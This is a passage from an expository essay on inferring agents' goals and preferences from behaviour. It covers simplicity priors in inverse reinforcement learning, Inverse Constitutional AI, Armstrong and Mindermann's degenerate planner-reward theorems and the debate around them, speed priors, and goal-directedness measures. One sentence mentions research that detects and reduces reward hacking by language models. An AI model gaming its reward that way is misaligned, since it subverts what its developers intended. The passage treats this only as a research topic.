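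The same mice therefore have two, three or five goals, depending on the model and the penalty. Held-out likelihood protects against fitting noise, but it doesn't otherwise favor short descriptions. A habit that recurs in new data improves the predictions even if no one would call it a goal. Sheng and colleagues found that the likelihood also kept rising up to six goals in recordings of people operating a robot arm. They presented the version with four because further goals split the behavior into segments too short to interpret.

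Zhu and colleagues made a similar decision when modeling nine mice choosing between two water spouts. Two and three goals scored about equally well on BIC, and they picked three because it made more biological sense. In the same experiment, held-out data clearly favored a model that took three past trials into account. Predictions improved as the model used more trials, up to three, and then became worse.

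A reward with fewer parameters can also predict people's behavior better. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) modeled visitors walking around a museum gallery with 13 exhibits. Their 15-parameter reward depended on the distance, in a curved space, between a learned point and a list of features of the visitor's location. It predicted visitors' paths and final positions better than a neural network with 1,601 parameters. Simpler formulas with a similar number of parameters did worse, so the form of the reward mattered as well as its size. The data are very limited, with 18 walks for training and only four for the final test.

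### Compressing preferences into principles

Developers often train and evaluate language models with records of which of two responses a person preferred, but these records don't include the reasons. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to summarize these records in a "constitution", a short list of written principles that lets a language model reconstruct the choices. They look for the list of at most n principles that lets the model reconstruct the largest share of choices correctly.

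A language model proposes principles that could explain individual choices. The algorithm then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and has the model apply it to every pair of responses. It discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs and keeps the n with the largest surplus of right answers over wrong ones.

Findeis and colleagues describe n as a form of regularization, because a small n limits overfitting. They varied it on 30 artificial choices that followed three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon to raspberry ice cream. Average agreement was 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three principles would have been enough in theory, but only if the algorithm found one for each rule. The researchers measured agreement on the same 30 choices that had produced the principles, so this test couldn't show whether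 a longer list overfits.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested the method on held-out choices from three larger datasets, with six language models. They also improved it by discarding weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones. Adding more than 20 to 30 principles improved agreement little. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of choices by members of the public, agreement fell because weaker principles began to outvote better ones. The original method also overfit with 30 principles. When a majority vote among them decided each choice, agreement averaged 69.5% on the training data but 60.7% on new data. The improved method raised agreement on new data to 64.6%.

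Limiting the number of principles penalizes length much less than counting bits does. Apart from the standard opening, "Select the response that", a short principle has about 30 letters. At one bit per letter, which is very efficient for English, 30 principles take about 900 bits. Getting 65% of the choices right saves only about 0.07 bits per choice compared with guessing, or about 53 bits for a training set of 800. At that rate, the list would have to cover nearly 14,000 choices before it shortened the total description. The list doesn't compress these datasets in the MDL sense, but it may still be worth having because it is meant for people to read.

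*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a penalty on individual principles. A principle's score is the number of choices it predicts correctly, divided by the sum of the number of choices it applies to and a constant α. If α is 5, a principle that is right the only time it applies scores 0.17, while one that is right 80 times out of 100 scores 0.76. As with exception clauses, a principle that explains only one choice is unlikely to be included.

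The language model that applies the principles also affects the result. Clifford and colleagues found that when two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favored 72% of the time, while a single model asked again agreed with itself 81% of the time. Part of the explanation is therefore in the model rather than the written list, just as the length of a program depends on the language that runs it. Different lists can also fit the data about equally well. From the same set of choices, two models produced constitutions with very different content, one more concerned with relationships and the other with practical advice, but the constitutions reached 65.7% and 66.0% agreement on new choices.

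Researchers also apply IRL to the behavior of language models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends using it to examine the objectives a model acquired in training. *IR³* (2026) uses a form of IRL to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards in ways its developers didn't intend.

### Tests built around simple rewards

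In most experiments where researchers knew the true reward, they had designed it to be simple. It had five switches in one test and two features in another, and the artificial preferences followed three rules. Success in such a test shows that the algorithm works when its assumption of simplicity holds, but not that real agents have rewards with few switches or features.

No one knows the true reward behind the behavior of mice, museum visitors or people who rate responses, so researchers can only check predictions. Very different explanations can predict almost equally well, as the two constitutions show.

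A more demanding test would use complicated true rewards, such as one that takes new, unrelated values at each of 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm of Shehab, Tercan and Ozay would correctly return 49 switches. But every choice of ν would also give 49 switches, so a preference for fewer switches would no longer help the observer choose among them. With an estimated policy, the algorithm could wrongly return long stretches of constant reward until the observer had enough data to rule them out.

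## Does a simplicity prior still work when the agent's rationality is unknown?

So far the observer has known the planner, including how often the walker slips, and only had to infer the reward. With a real person, the observer has to infer both from the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone then cannot rule out any reward. They also prove that some absurd explanations have nearly the shortest possible descriptions, so a simplicity prior ranks them near the top.

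### Any reward fits any policy

The setup has a set of states, a finite set of actions, and known consequences for each action, but no reward. A candidate reward R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each state. A policy π picks one action per state. A planner p turns a reward into a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

Assuming that the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise, is generous, but it separates the problem from a shortage of data. The policy gives one action for each state. This is not a serious restriction, because a state can include the whole history and a policy can imitate randomness.

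The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives.

Suppose the walker heads for column 9 from every cell. An observer can still claim that the walker wants to be in column 1, by pairing that reward with a planner that produces the eastbound policy for any reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann contrast the ambiguity created by an unknown planner with two familiar kinds. The first, shifting or rescaling a reward, is harmless. The second arises when two rewards imply the same behavior only in some environments, and an observer can resolve it by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough others. Watching more environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because for either reward, some planner returns the observed policy in every one of them.

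In Bayesian terms, the observer needs the probability of the policy under each reward, which is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without a prior P(p) over planners, this probability is undefined. A uniform prior defines it but teaches the observer nothing. Take a finite list of rewards, and let every possible function from those rewards to the grid's 4^100 policies be equally likely. For any reward on the list, exactly one planner in 4^100 turns it into the observed policy. Since this share is the same for every reward, the posterior over rewards equals the prior.

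Armstrong and Mindermann regard the theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is. Here, the agent's behavior corresponds to the "is" and its reward to the "ought".

### Half of the worst possible regret

Now suppose an assistant has to act on the person's behalf. If it follows the policy π and the person's true reward is R, its regret is

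Reg(π, R) = (value of the best policy for R) − (value of π under R)

Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2017), a study of agents that see a distorted version of their reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward. The assistant can't rule that reward out, because every reward is compatible with the person's behavior.

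The proof of the bound relies on the negative of every candidate reward also being a candidate. Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose a policy b has this regret under the reward R. The best policy for R is then worth M more than b. Let x be the assistant's regret under R, so the assistant's policy is worth M − x more than b. Under −R, all values change sign, so b is worth M − x more than the assistant's policy, and the assistant's regret is at least M − x. Since x and M − x add up to M, at least one of them is M/2 or more.

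For example, suppose the assistant chooses once between two doors, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Picking the worse door can lose up to 2 compared with picking the better one. An assistant that tosses a coin loses at most 1 on average, and the bound implies that no method of choosing has a smaller worst-case average loss.

A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 NeurIPS submission saw little new in this part and urged them to emphasize their result on simplicity instead. That advice seems right, because nobody should expect to learn the reward without any assumption about the planner. The interesting question is whether a mild assumption is enough.

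### Three degenerate pairs

The mild assumption is a simplicity prior over pairs of a planner p and a reward R. Each pair gets the weight 2^(−K(p, R)), where K is now the description length of the planner and the reward together. Simplicity priors usually overcome "no free lunch" results, which show that no learning method works without assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that three degenerate planner-reward pairs, each compatible with any given policy π, have very short descriptions. Two of the pairs use the policy-matching reward, one of them with its sign reversed.

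| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the walker | What an assistant with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and follows a routine | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Policy-matching | Wants to make exactly these moves | Repeat the walker's moves |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Policy-matching with the sign reversed | Dislikes every move it makes | Avoid the walker's moves |

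The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward of the greedy pair. For any planner p, the planner −p reverses the sign of the reward it is given and then does what p would do, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Giving −p the reward −R therefore produces the same policy as giving p the reward R.

### The proofs

The proofs compare lengths in a language that can express a few basic operations briefly: running a planner on a reward, reversing signs, and turning a policy into an indifferent planner or a policy-matching reward. Starting from any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π, these operations give four conversions:

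- to the indifferent planner with zero reward
- to the greedy planner with the policy-matching reward
- to the anti-greedy planner with the reversed policy-matching reward
- to the sign-reversed twin (−p, −R)

A language is c-reasonable if none of these conversions lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that c is small for ordinary programming languages. The greedy planner, for example, is little more than a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.

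Each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest pair compatible with π. Converting that shortest pair to a degenerate one adds at most c bits, and the result can't be shorter than the original because it is also compatible with π.

The description lengths of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits. Reversing both signs converts either pair into the other, and adds at most c bits in each direction.

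These proofs assume nothing about people, but they depend on the language, since a contrived one could again make any chosen pair the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be intuitively low, and they acknowledge that no one has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Two "comparable" pairs can also differ by c bits, so if c is 20, one may have a million times the prior weight of the other. The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that the constant in the draft's theorem could be large, and that the number of pairs in the low-complexity group grows exponentially with it. The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are near the top of the ranking, but not which pair comes first.

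### Why can't fit separate the pairs?

A longer hypothesis can overtake a shorter one only by fitting the behavior better. Compatible pairs all predict the same action in every state, so no observation can change the relative probabilities the prior assigns them.

With a fixed planner, description length penalized the policy-matching reward because that reward needed a 200-bit table. With a free planner, information can move between the planner and the reward. The observer can compress the policy as "go to this cell by the shortest route", put that program in an indifferent planner, and set the reward to zero. The same program could also be the core of a policy-matching reward. In both cases, every regularity that shortens the sensible explanation also shortens the degenerate pair.

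Armstrong and Mindermann point out that limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help. The pair with the indifferent planner has the simplest possible reward, and the pair with the greedy planner has about the simplest possible planner. An observer could instead require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but admits mixtures of them. For example, the walker might follow a routine, indifferent to reward, in the western half of the grid and greedily collect policy-matching rewards in the eastern half.

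### What Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture

The theorems don't determine where the reasonable pair ranks. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about which behavior is rational and which is biased. They conjecture that the reasonable pair's description is not close to the shortest, in which case the simplicity prior favors the degenerate pairs over it. They describe their three arguments for this as mostly qualitative, because anyone who could define the reasonable pair formally would have nearly solved the problem.

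Human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable pair of planner and reward function has to specify how strong this anchoring bias is in each situation, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judging whether someone is being irrational feels easy to people, but like recognizing a face, it is hard to program.

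Judgments of rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects what people say about their own values. Choosing one reasonable pair of reward function and rationality model therefore takes information that isn't in the policy.

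Philosophers and economists have long looked for a way to infer preferences from behavior, but no one has found a simple method. The most explicit proposal, revealed preference, assumes that people choose what they want, so it treats every failure as intended.

The draft that the reviewers read had a theorem in place of the conjecture. The theorem's key premise was that the person's biases remain complicated even when the policy is known. One reviewer called this a strong, unjustified assumption, but found the explanation in the response to the reviews convincing.

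### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the arguments in his LessWrong post of October 7, 2019, *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (GreaterWrong, 2019). He accepts the proofs but points out that they are consistent with what he calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which says that the reasonable pair is the shortest way to generate the person's behavior.

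If this hypothesis is true, the degenerate pairs rank near the top only because they contain the reasonable pair. An indifferent planner has to include a program for the policy, and the shortest one would be "run the reasonable planner on the reasonable reward". The wrapper around that program adds a few bits, so an observer who searched in order of length would find the reasonable pair first.

In the grid example, the size of the grid can determine which pair is shorter. Suppose a program for the walker's rational planner takes 300 bits and the indifferent wrapper takes 15 (both figures are invented). On the 10-by-10 grid, the rational planner and goal together take 306.64 bits. An indifferent planner that contains only the 200-bit table of moves takes 215, so the degenerate pair is about 92 bits shorter. On a 100-by-100 grid, the table grows to 20,000 bits, while the rational planner and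 goal take 313.29. The shortest indifferent planner then contains the rational planner and the goal instead of the table, and takes 328.29 bits. The reasonable pair is 15 bits shorter than this one, which makes it 32,768 times as probable.

Kokotajlo answers each argument for the conjecture:

- The reasonable pair may be very complicated and still be the shortest generator of the behavior. The behavior comes from a huge neural network in a varied world, so every generator will be long. Only relative length matters.
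- The reasonable pair does contain more information than the policy, but so does every program that generates the policy. A program always settles some details that its output doesn't, and this doesn't make the output's shortest program longer than the output's own complexity, because the two are equal by definition.
- People's failure to find a simple method is weak evidence, because no one has finished physics either.

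The points about relative length and extra information are correct, so the arguments don't establish the conjecture. In the discussion under the post, Armstrong tried to repair the argument about information. A reasonable pair determines both the policy and a bias function, which gives the size of the person's mistake in every state. The pair's description must therefore be about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. The bias function is very complicated for a real person, but it is trivial for the three degenerate pairs because their loss is the same at every step (0 for two of them and 1 for the anti-greedy pair). So unless the observer can derive the biases from the policy in some simple way, the reasonable pair must be longer than the degenerate ones.

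Kokotajlo replied that Armstrong's argument assumes what it was meant to prove, and he was right. If the reasonable pair is the shortest generator of the policy, one can derive the biases by finding that generator and reading them off. This method is simple to state, but no one can carry it out because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Armstrong treated the lack of any known method as evidence that no simple one exists, but this evidence is weak because a simple method could still be impossible to run.

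Kokotajlo himself gives a version of a better argument for the conjecture. He expects that the shortest explanation of a person's behavior will use concepts from a future science of the mind and won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward, so people would have to debate which of its many components count as goals and which as limitations. A commenter similarly doubted that people have a reward in their heads that drives what they do. If they are right, the reasonable pair needs a description of the mechanism plus instructions for dividing it, while the indifferent planner needs only the mechanism and a short wrapper. No one knows how many bits the instructions would take, but based on the arguments about culture and changing judgments, they would probably take more than the wrapper. The conjecture is therefore unproved but plausible, and Kokotajlo also suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient.

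### Near-ties that are not wrappers

The same commenter raised a problem that doesn't depend on the conjecture. If N pairs have about the same complexity as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the shortest is about 1/N. Kokotajlo answered that Occam's razor doesn't pick at random. Any theory T has many variants that add a pointless twist, but the description of each variant has to include T, so it is longer.

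This answer works for wrappers and twists, at least if the observer uses only the top-ranked pair. It works less well if the observer averages over pairs. A thousand variants that are each 10 bits longer than T together have 1,000/1,024 of T's weight, so T would have a posterior probability of only about 51%.

The answer doesn't work for planner-reward pairs that are not variants of each other. One example is the walker who always misses the same shortcut. The observer can add a clause to the reward, so that the walker wants to go the long way in that cell, or to the planner, so that the walker forgets the shortcut there. Both clauses take 8.23 bits and predict the same moves, and neither pair is a twisted version of the other. An assistant would show the walker the shortcut if the clause is in the planner and avoid the shortcut if it is in the reward.

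A walker with 15 such habits has 2^15, or 32,768, compatible pairs of nearly equal length. Each pair counts a different set of habits as mistakes and the rest as wishes. The shortest pair might be the true one, but only by luck, because the small differences in length come from how the language encodes planners and rewards. These pairs are more dangerous than the degenerate ones because they look sensible.

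Armstrong described the same difficulty. He wrote that two bits of information are enough to rule out the three known degenerate pairs, but other pairs, almost as degenerate, would then take their place. Ruling those out takes more information, and an observer who has ruled them all out has in effect specified the right pair by hand. The 15 habits support this, since sorting them takes one bit each and the behavior supplies none of those bits.

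Kokotajlo offers an everyday case in which people seem to infer preferences by simplicity. Someone professes concern for the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective causes. One explanation is that this person wants to help and has a separate excuse for each failure. A shorter one is that this person wants to appear to care. Most people would find the shorter explanation more convincing. However, it is shorter only if excuses add enough to the description length and the observer assumes the person is fairly good at getting what they want. The observer has already restricted the planner, so the case resembles the earlier comparisons between a goal and a list of exception clauses.

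### Would the same reasoning condemn physics?

Kokotajlo's most ambitious argument is that if degenerate pairs show that Occam's razor can't find human preferences, they should also show that it can't find the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by combining laws with initial conditions. The laws correspond to the planner and the initial conditions to the reward. One degenerate pair has empty initial conditions and the single law "E happens". Another has E itself as the initial conditions and laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest pair.

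The usual answer in the thread was that physicists mainly want predictions, and a degenerate pair predicts just as well as the real laws. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the Occam's razor paper by one of its authors, illustrates this with "Angel General Relativity", in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could favor Einstein's theory over this one, but an engineer could use either. In contrast, two explanations of a person's preferences can predict the same behavior and still have vastly different consequences once an AI system maximizes the inferred reward. In the discussion of that post, a commenter imagined a person who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. One explanation treats drinking coffee as a mistake, another treats avoiding heroin as a mistake, and both can fit everything the person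 does.

Kokotajlo replied that science also has to answer counterfactual questions. A physicist asked whether any missiles would have flown if the nuclear launch codes had been posted on the internet would change the initial conditions and apply the same laws. If the only law is that E happens, the answer is always that nothing would have changed, so the degenerate pair fails in physics as well.

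He is right that science involves more than predicting actual events, but a person's planner still differs from a law of physics in two ways. One commenter pointed out that the laws of physics turn events into other events, and that history contains countless examples of the same law at work. An observer sees a person's planner produce only one policy and never sees the reward it started from. Asking the walker to head for a cell the observer chooses could supply more examples, but only if the walker really adopts that goal.

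The other difference is what perfect prediction would achieve. Another commenter noted that a program that predicts sequences can answer counterfactual questions without separating laws from conditions, because the user can add the imagined event to the data and ask what comes next. Similarly, a complete policy already includes what the person would do in situations that never arise. Armstrong argued, it seems correctly, that physicists with unlimited data and computing power would have solved their problem, whereas an observer with the complete policy would still have to decide what the person wants. In both fields, Occam's razor doesn't determine how to divide an explanation into parts. An assistant that has to maximize the reward needs that division, though physicists can usually manage without it.

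One commenter suggested that the observer has more evidence than this, because people say things like "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now instead of watching TV", which is direct information about the division. Armstrong answered that speech is also behavior, so the observer needs an assumption about when people tell the truth about themselves. The indifferent planner fits this evidence too, because its routine outputs the sentence about exercise along with the rest of the behavior.

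### Do speed priors help?

Kokotajlo suspected that a prior based only on length would also fail because a short program might simulate a whole universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings eventually arise and write out someone's policy in giant letters. A program that runs this universe until the letters appear and then reads them could be a very short description of that person's behavior, although it would take an immense time to run. He suggested that a speed prior, which also penalizes running time, might suit a finite mind better.

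Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered speed priors in an appendix. They examine two measures:

Kt = (length of the planner's program) + (length of the reward's program) + log t

KT = (length of the planner's program) + (length of the reward's program) + t

Here t is the time needed to run the planner on the reward. If the logarithm has base 2, doubling the time adds one bit to Kt, so a simulation that takes 2^1,000 steps adds 1,000 bits. KT penalizes the same simulation so heavily that it has no chance of ranking well. Both measures therefore solve the problem of the flaming letters.

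Kt and KT, which add a penalty for running time to description length, don't remove the degenerate planner-reward pairs. The indifferent planner ignores its reward and runs the policy once, so it takes hardly any longer than the policy itself. The greedy planner looks slower because it checks the reward of every action, and each check runs the policy again. With four actions, this quadruples the time. That adds only 2 bits to Kt, which counts the logarithm of the time, but could add an enormous amount to KT, which counts the time itself.

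Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the repetition by letting planners read the program that computes the reward. A modified greedy planner first checks whether this program has the standard form of a policy-matching reward. If so, it extracts the policy, runs it once and returns the answer. Otherwise, it compares the actions as usual. It always gives the same output as the greedy planner, but on a policy-matching reward it is nearly as fast as the policy alone. They only sketch the proof, and letting planners read programs changes the setup. But the indifferent planner doesn't need this change, and one degenerate pair is enough to cause the problem.

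Kokotajlo's objection also applies here. The reasonable pair might be the best generator of the behavior when speed counts. If so, the indifferent planner would again be a wrapper around that pair. The speed prior changes which programs compete to generate the behavior, but it affects how the observer divides the winning program into planner and reward no more than length does.

### The sign of the reward

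Sign reversal remains a problem even if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true. The negated pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behavior as the reasonable pair (p, R) and is at most c bits longer. It describes a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always fails to get it. An assistant that accepted the negated pair would follow the best policy for −R, which is the worst policy for R.

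Kokotajlo objected that any theory has a twin of this kind, made by inverting its parts so that the changes cancel out. He argued that if such twins were a problem, Occam's razor would be useless everywhere, and it clearly isn't. Armstrong replied that the razor's success in other fields shows that this one is different. A better explanation of the difference is that an inverted theory of physics is harmless because it gives the same predictions, whereas an inverted reward gives the opposite instructions.

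Kokotajlo could still say that the twin is a little longer, since it contains two extra negations, so a strict ranking would put it second. Averaging strengthens this point. If an observer considers only these two pairs and the twin is one bit longer, the twin has a probability of 1/3 and the average reward is (2/3)R − (1/3)R = R/3. The best policy for R/3 is also best for R, so even a one-bit advantage would lead the assistant to do the right thing.

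But the advantage comes from the language. In a language whose basic instruction finds the highest number in a list, a planner that maximizes is shorter than one that minimizes. If the basic instruction finds the lowest number instead, the order can reverse, and the average reward then has the wrong sign. If every pair were as long as its twin, the average over all compatible pairs would be zero everywhere, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer any policy. The behavior is the same in all three cases. It is sensible for an observer to choose the first language because people generally try to get what they want, but that is a normative assumption (one about what counts as rational or valued), and the observer could not have derived it from the walker's moves or the length of any program.

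## Can compression show that a goal is really there?

An observer who can't tell which goal an agent has may still want to know whether it has one. Every behavior is optimal for some reward function, so finding a goal that fits the behavior isn't enough. A stricter test requires the goal to be much shorter than a direct description of the behavior. On the walker's grid, "reach this cell" replaces a table of 100 moves, whereas a policy-matching reward only copies the table. Several researchers have built measures on this or related ideas. The measures differ in what they compare the goal with and whether they penalize its length.

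### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines an agent's telos as

telos = behavior complexity + w − utility complexity

Behavior complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the agent's next action from its past inputs and outputs. Utility complexity is the length of a utility function that the behavior maximizes, plus the bits needed to pick out the behavior from all those that maximize it. The observer uses the utility function that makes this sum smallest. The constant w is the length of a wrapper that turns any program for the behavior into a utility function that rewards exactly that behavior. Since the wrapper is always available, telos can't fall below zero.

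Under the zero utility, singling out the behavior takes bits for everything the utility fails to predict. For the person with an unrelated habit in each of the grid's 100 cells, whose behavior takes 200 bits to specify, the zero utility leaves all 200 to be specified. A utility function that settles the best move in only half the cells contains about 100 bits and leaves another 100. A policy-matching utility contains all 200. In total, none of these descriptions is shorter than the table, so this person's telos is at most about w.

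The essay contrasts a pocket calculator with an imagined AI that maximizes the number of paperclips. The calculator's goal would be to give the right answer to each input, which takes as long to describe as its behavior, so its telos is minimal. The paperclip maximizer's goal is much simpler than its behavior, because it responds to countless obstacles in complicated ways but a program that counts paperclips is short. The essay places humans in between, because their goals are not much simpler than the habits and drives that evolution gave them.

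### Why does plain description length leave so little room?

Flexible behavior may not need a long program, contrary to the assumption in the paperclip example. "Find the actions that produce the most paperclips, and take them" is a short program too, though a very slow one.

With the 300-bit planner assumed earlier, the walker's behavior takes 313.29 bits on a 100-by-100 grid and its goal alone takes 13.29, so its telos is 300 bits plus w. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, the figures are 319.93 and 19.93, and the difference is still 300 bits. On a grid of any size, the margin never exceeds the length of the planner, which is the same for every goal and depends on the programming language.

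The same limit applies whenever a program can work out the best behavior from the utility function. The essay's own definition can avoid this limit because it calculates expected utility by Solomonoff induction, which weights every possible environment by the length of its program and can't be computed. But the essay doesn't say that its large margins depend on this.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose instrumental rewards were one remedy for degenerate rewards, proposed a definition of "goal-directed intelligence" to deal with the difficulty. Let U be a utility function and ζ (zeta) a prior over environments, which represents the agent's initial beliefs about how the world responds to its actions. Every policy is optimal for some U and ζ, because U can be a policy-matching reward, or ζ can include the belief that any departure from the policy leads to disaster. But if U and ζ must also be much shorter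 than the policy, no policy seems to qualify, because "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is a description of the policy that is only a constant longer than U and ζ.

Kosoy's first solution was to count computing costs as well as length. A program produces a circuit, and the circuit chooses the actions. The complexity C of a policy then combines five quantities:

- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which determines the time needed per action
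- the memory the circuit needs
- the time the program takes to produce the circuit
- the memory the program needs

Each item adds to the total, but the two times are counted as logarithms, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much as writing n bits into the program. In machine learning terms, the last two items are the resources used in training, and the circuit is the trained model.

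Program length and computation can distinguish a goal from the behavior that serves it. A short, fast program can recognize checkmate, but playing chess well takes a long search at every move, or a large network and the computation to train it.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's definition says that a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some prior ζ and utility function U exist such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

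C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

Here ζ₀ is a reference prior that favors simple environments, and D, a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀. If no finite machine can match the expected utility of π, then g is infinite, and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed.

The inequality has to hold for every policy that does as well as π, not just π itself, so a needlessly long program doesn't help an agent satisfy it. The zero utility fails without a separate penalty for singling out the behavior, because a policy that always takes the same action is very short and does as well as any other.

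Kosoy later realized that the definition also works with description length alone if ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior. This prior is an uncomputable mixture of computable environments, so "the optimal policy for U and ζ₀" is no longer a program that anyone could run, and a program that does equally well may have to be much longer than U.

In the discussion of the proposal, a commenter objected that a wrapper can turn any policy into a reward function, and that any method of compressing this reward also compresses the policy, so the policy can never be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy agreed and said this is why the definition discards such rewards. With the wrapper, C(U) is about equal to C(π), so g is about zero. Other rewards can be far simpler than every policy that does well on them, and one such reward is enough to make g large, even though the contrived reward always exists.

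The treatment of contrived priors is less convincing. Kosoy writes that encoding the policy in the prior can't help because it would leave no difference in complexity. But the divergence runs from ζ₀ to ζ, so a prior that gives ζ₀ a weight of 1/1,024 incurs a penalty of at most 10 bits, whatever it does with the remaining weight. Suppose it puts the remaining weight on a world where the agent is rewarded for as long as it follows a patternless list of moves, and never again after deviating. With a discount factor of 0.99, any policy that does as well has to copy nearly 700 moves, which takes almost 1,400 bits if there are four actions. Reciting a random list would then count as highly intelligent. Penalizing the description length of ζ itself would prevent this, because the penalty would include the length of the list.

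### Do intelligent agents have unique goals?

If a large gap between policy and goal could arise for only one goal, compression could identify the goal as well as detect that there is one. Kosoy conjectured something close to this. If a policy is highly intelligent with respect to U and ζ, and equally so with respect to another utility function and prior, then an agent that behaved optimally by the second pair would, under the conjecture, also do almost as well as possible by the first. If the conjecture holds, the remaining ambiguity about the goal would be nearly harmless.

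Kosoy presented the conjecture in opposition to Armstrong's view that behavior alone can't reveal preferences. A commenter pointed out that two different utility functions could have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that the aim was to act well according to the unknown utility function, not necessarily to identify it. An observer can serve an optimal agent by copying it. It would be harder and more useful to watch an agent that does its best with limited computing power, then use more computing power to do better on its behalf.

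Kosoy thinks the formal version of the conjecture is probably false, though another version might be true. Even a true version would not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, because the definition assumes an agent that maximizes its utility, which excludes the sign-reversed pair and an indifferent planner.

### An agent or a device?

Another way to test for a goal is to use Bayes' rule to compare a goal-based explanation of the behavior with a mechanical one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of explaining a system. We can take the physical stance and predict the system from its mechanism, or take the intentional stance and predict it by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict mechanically. A program that plays Go may consist of a huge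 list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short and useful description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room warm" are about equally simple.

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if a rule from inputs to outputs explains it, and an agent if a goal does. They give the two possibilities equal prior weight, so that

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

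M_g is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over all goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over all mechanical rules. Each goal has a noise model much like the walker's, averaged over all possible error rates.

If both averages use a simplicity prior, the comparison has the same problem as the telos margin. The list of devices includes an interpreter, a program that takes a goal and acts on it, so the agent explanation can never be ahead by more than the interpreter's length. A policy-matching goal likewise limits how far the device explanation can be ahead. Both limits depend on the programming language. Orseau and colleagues suggest using a speed prior for devices, so that the interpreter is penalized for its running time. This creates the opposite problem, because agents are not penalized for planning time and everything may start to look like an agent. They therefore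 suggest a weight of 2^(−2L) for a goal of L bits, which counts each goal's length twice. The doubling penalizes sensible goals as well as contrived ones, and Orseau and colleagues give no deeper reason for the number two.

The experiments didn't test these penalties. They used a small maze with four colored balloons, and the only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, with all four goals weighted equally. Devices chose each move based on their last move and the type of cell in front of them, which allows 4^24 deterministic rules. The table gives the bits needed to encode each path under the two explanations, converted from natural logarithms.

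| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Following walls | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The classifications match intuition. The system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a mechanical rule explained its path even less well. The system that changed its mind counted as an agent only because the researchers allowed goals to switch. With a fixed goal, describing its path took 132.9 bits, and it would have been classified as a device.

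Random movement shows a limit of comparing only two explanations. Encoding 100 moves as pure chance takes 200 bits, and neither explanation used fewer, yet the formula gave the device explanation a probability of 92%. The wall-follower's result also depended on the short list of goals. "Turn right at every wall" was available as a rule but not as a goal, and adding it would have required deciding how many bits to assign it.

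### Goals without a mechanical rival

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had earlier applied Bayes' rule to goals without a separate category for devices. His aim was ethical. Preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy preferences as far as possible, needs a way to tell which physical objects have preferences and what they are. He used cellular automata, simple model worlds in which cells change state by fixed rules. For a pattern s of cells at time i, the probability of a utility function u is

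P(u | s at i) = P(s at i | u) × P(u) / P(s at i)

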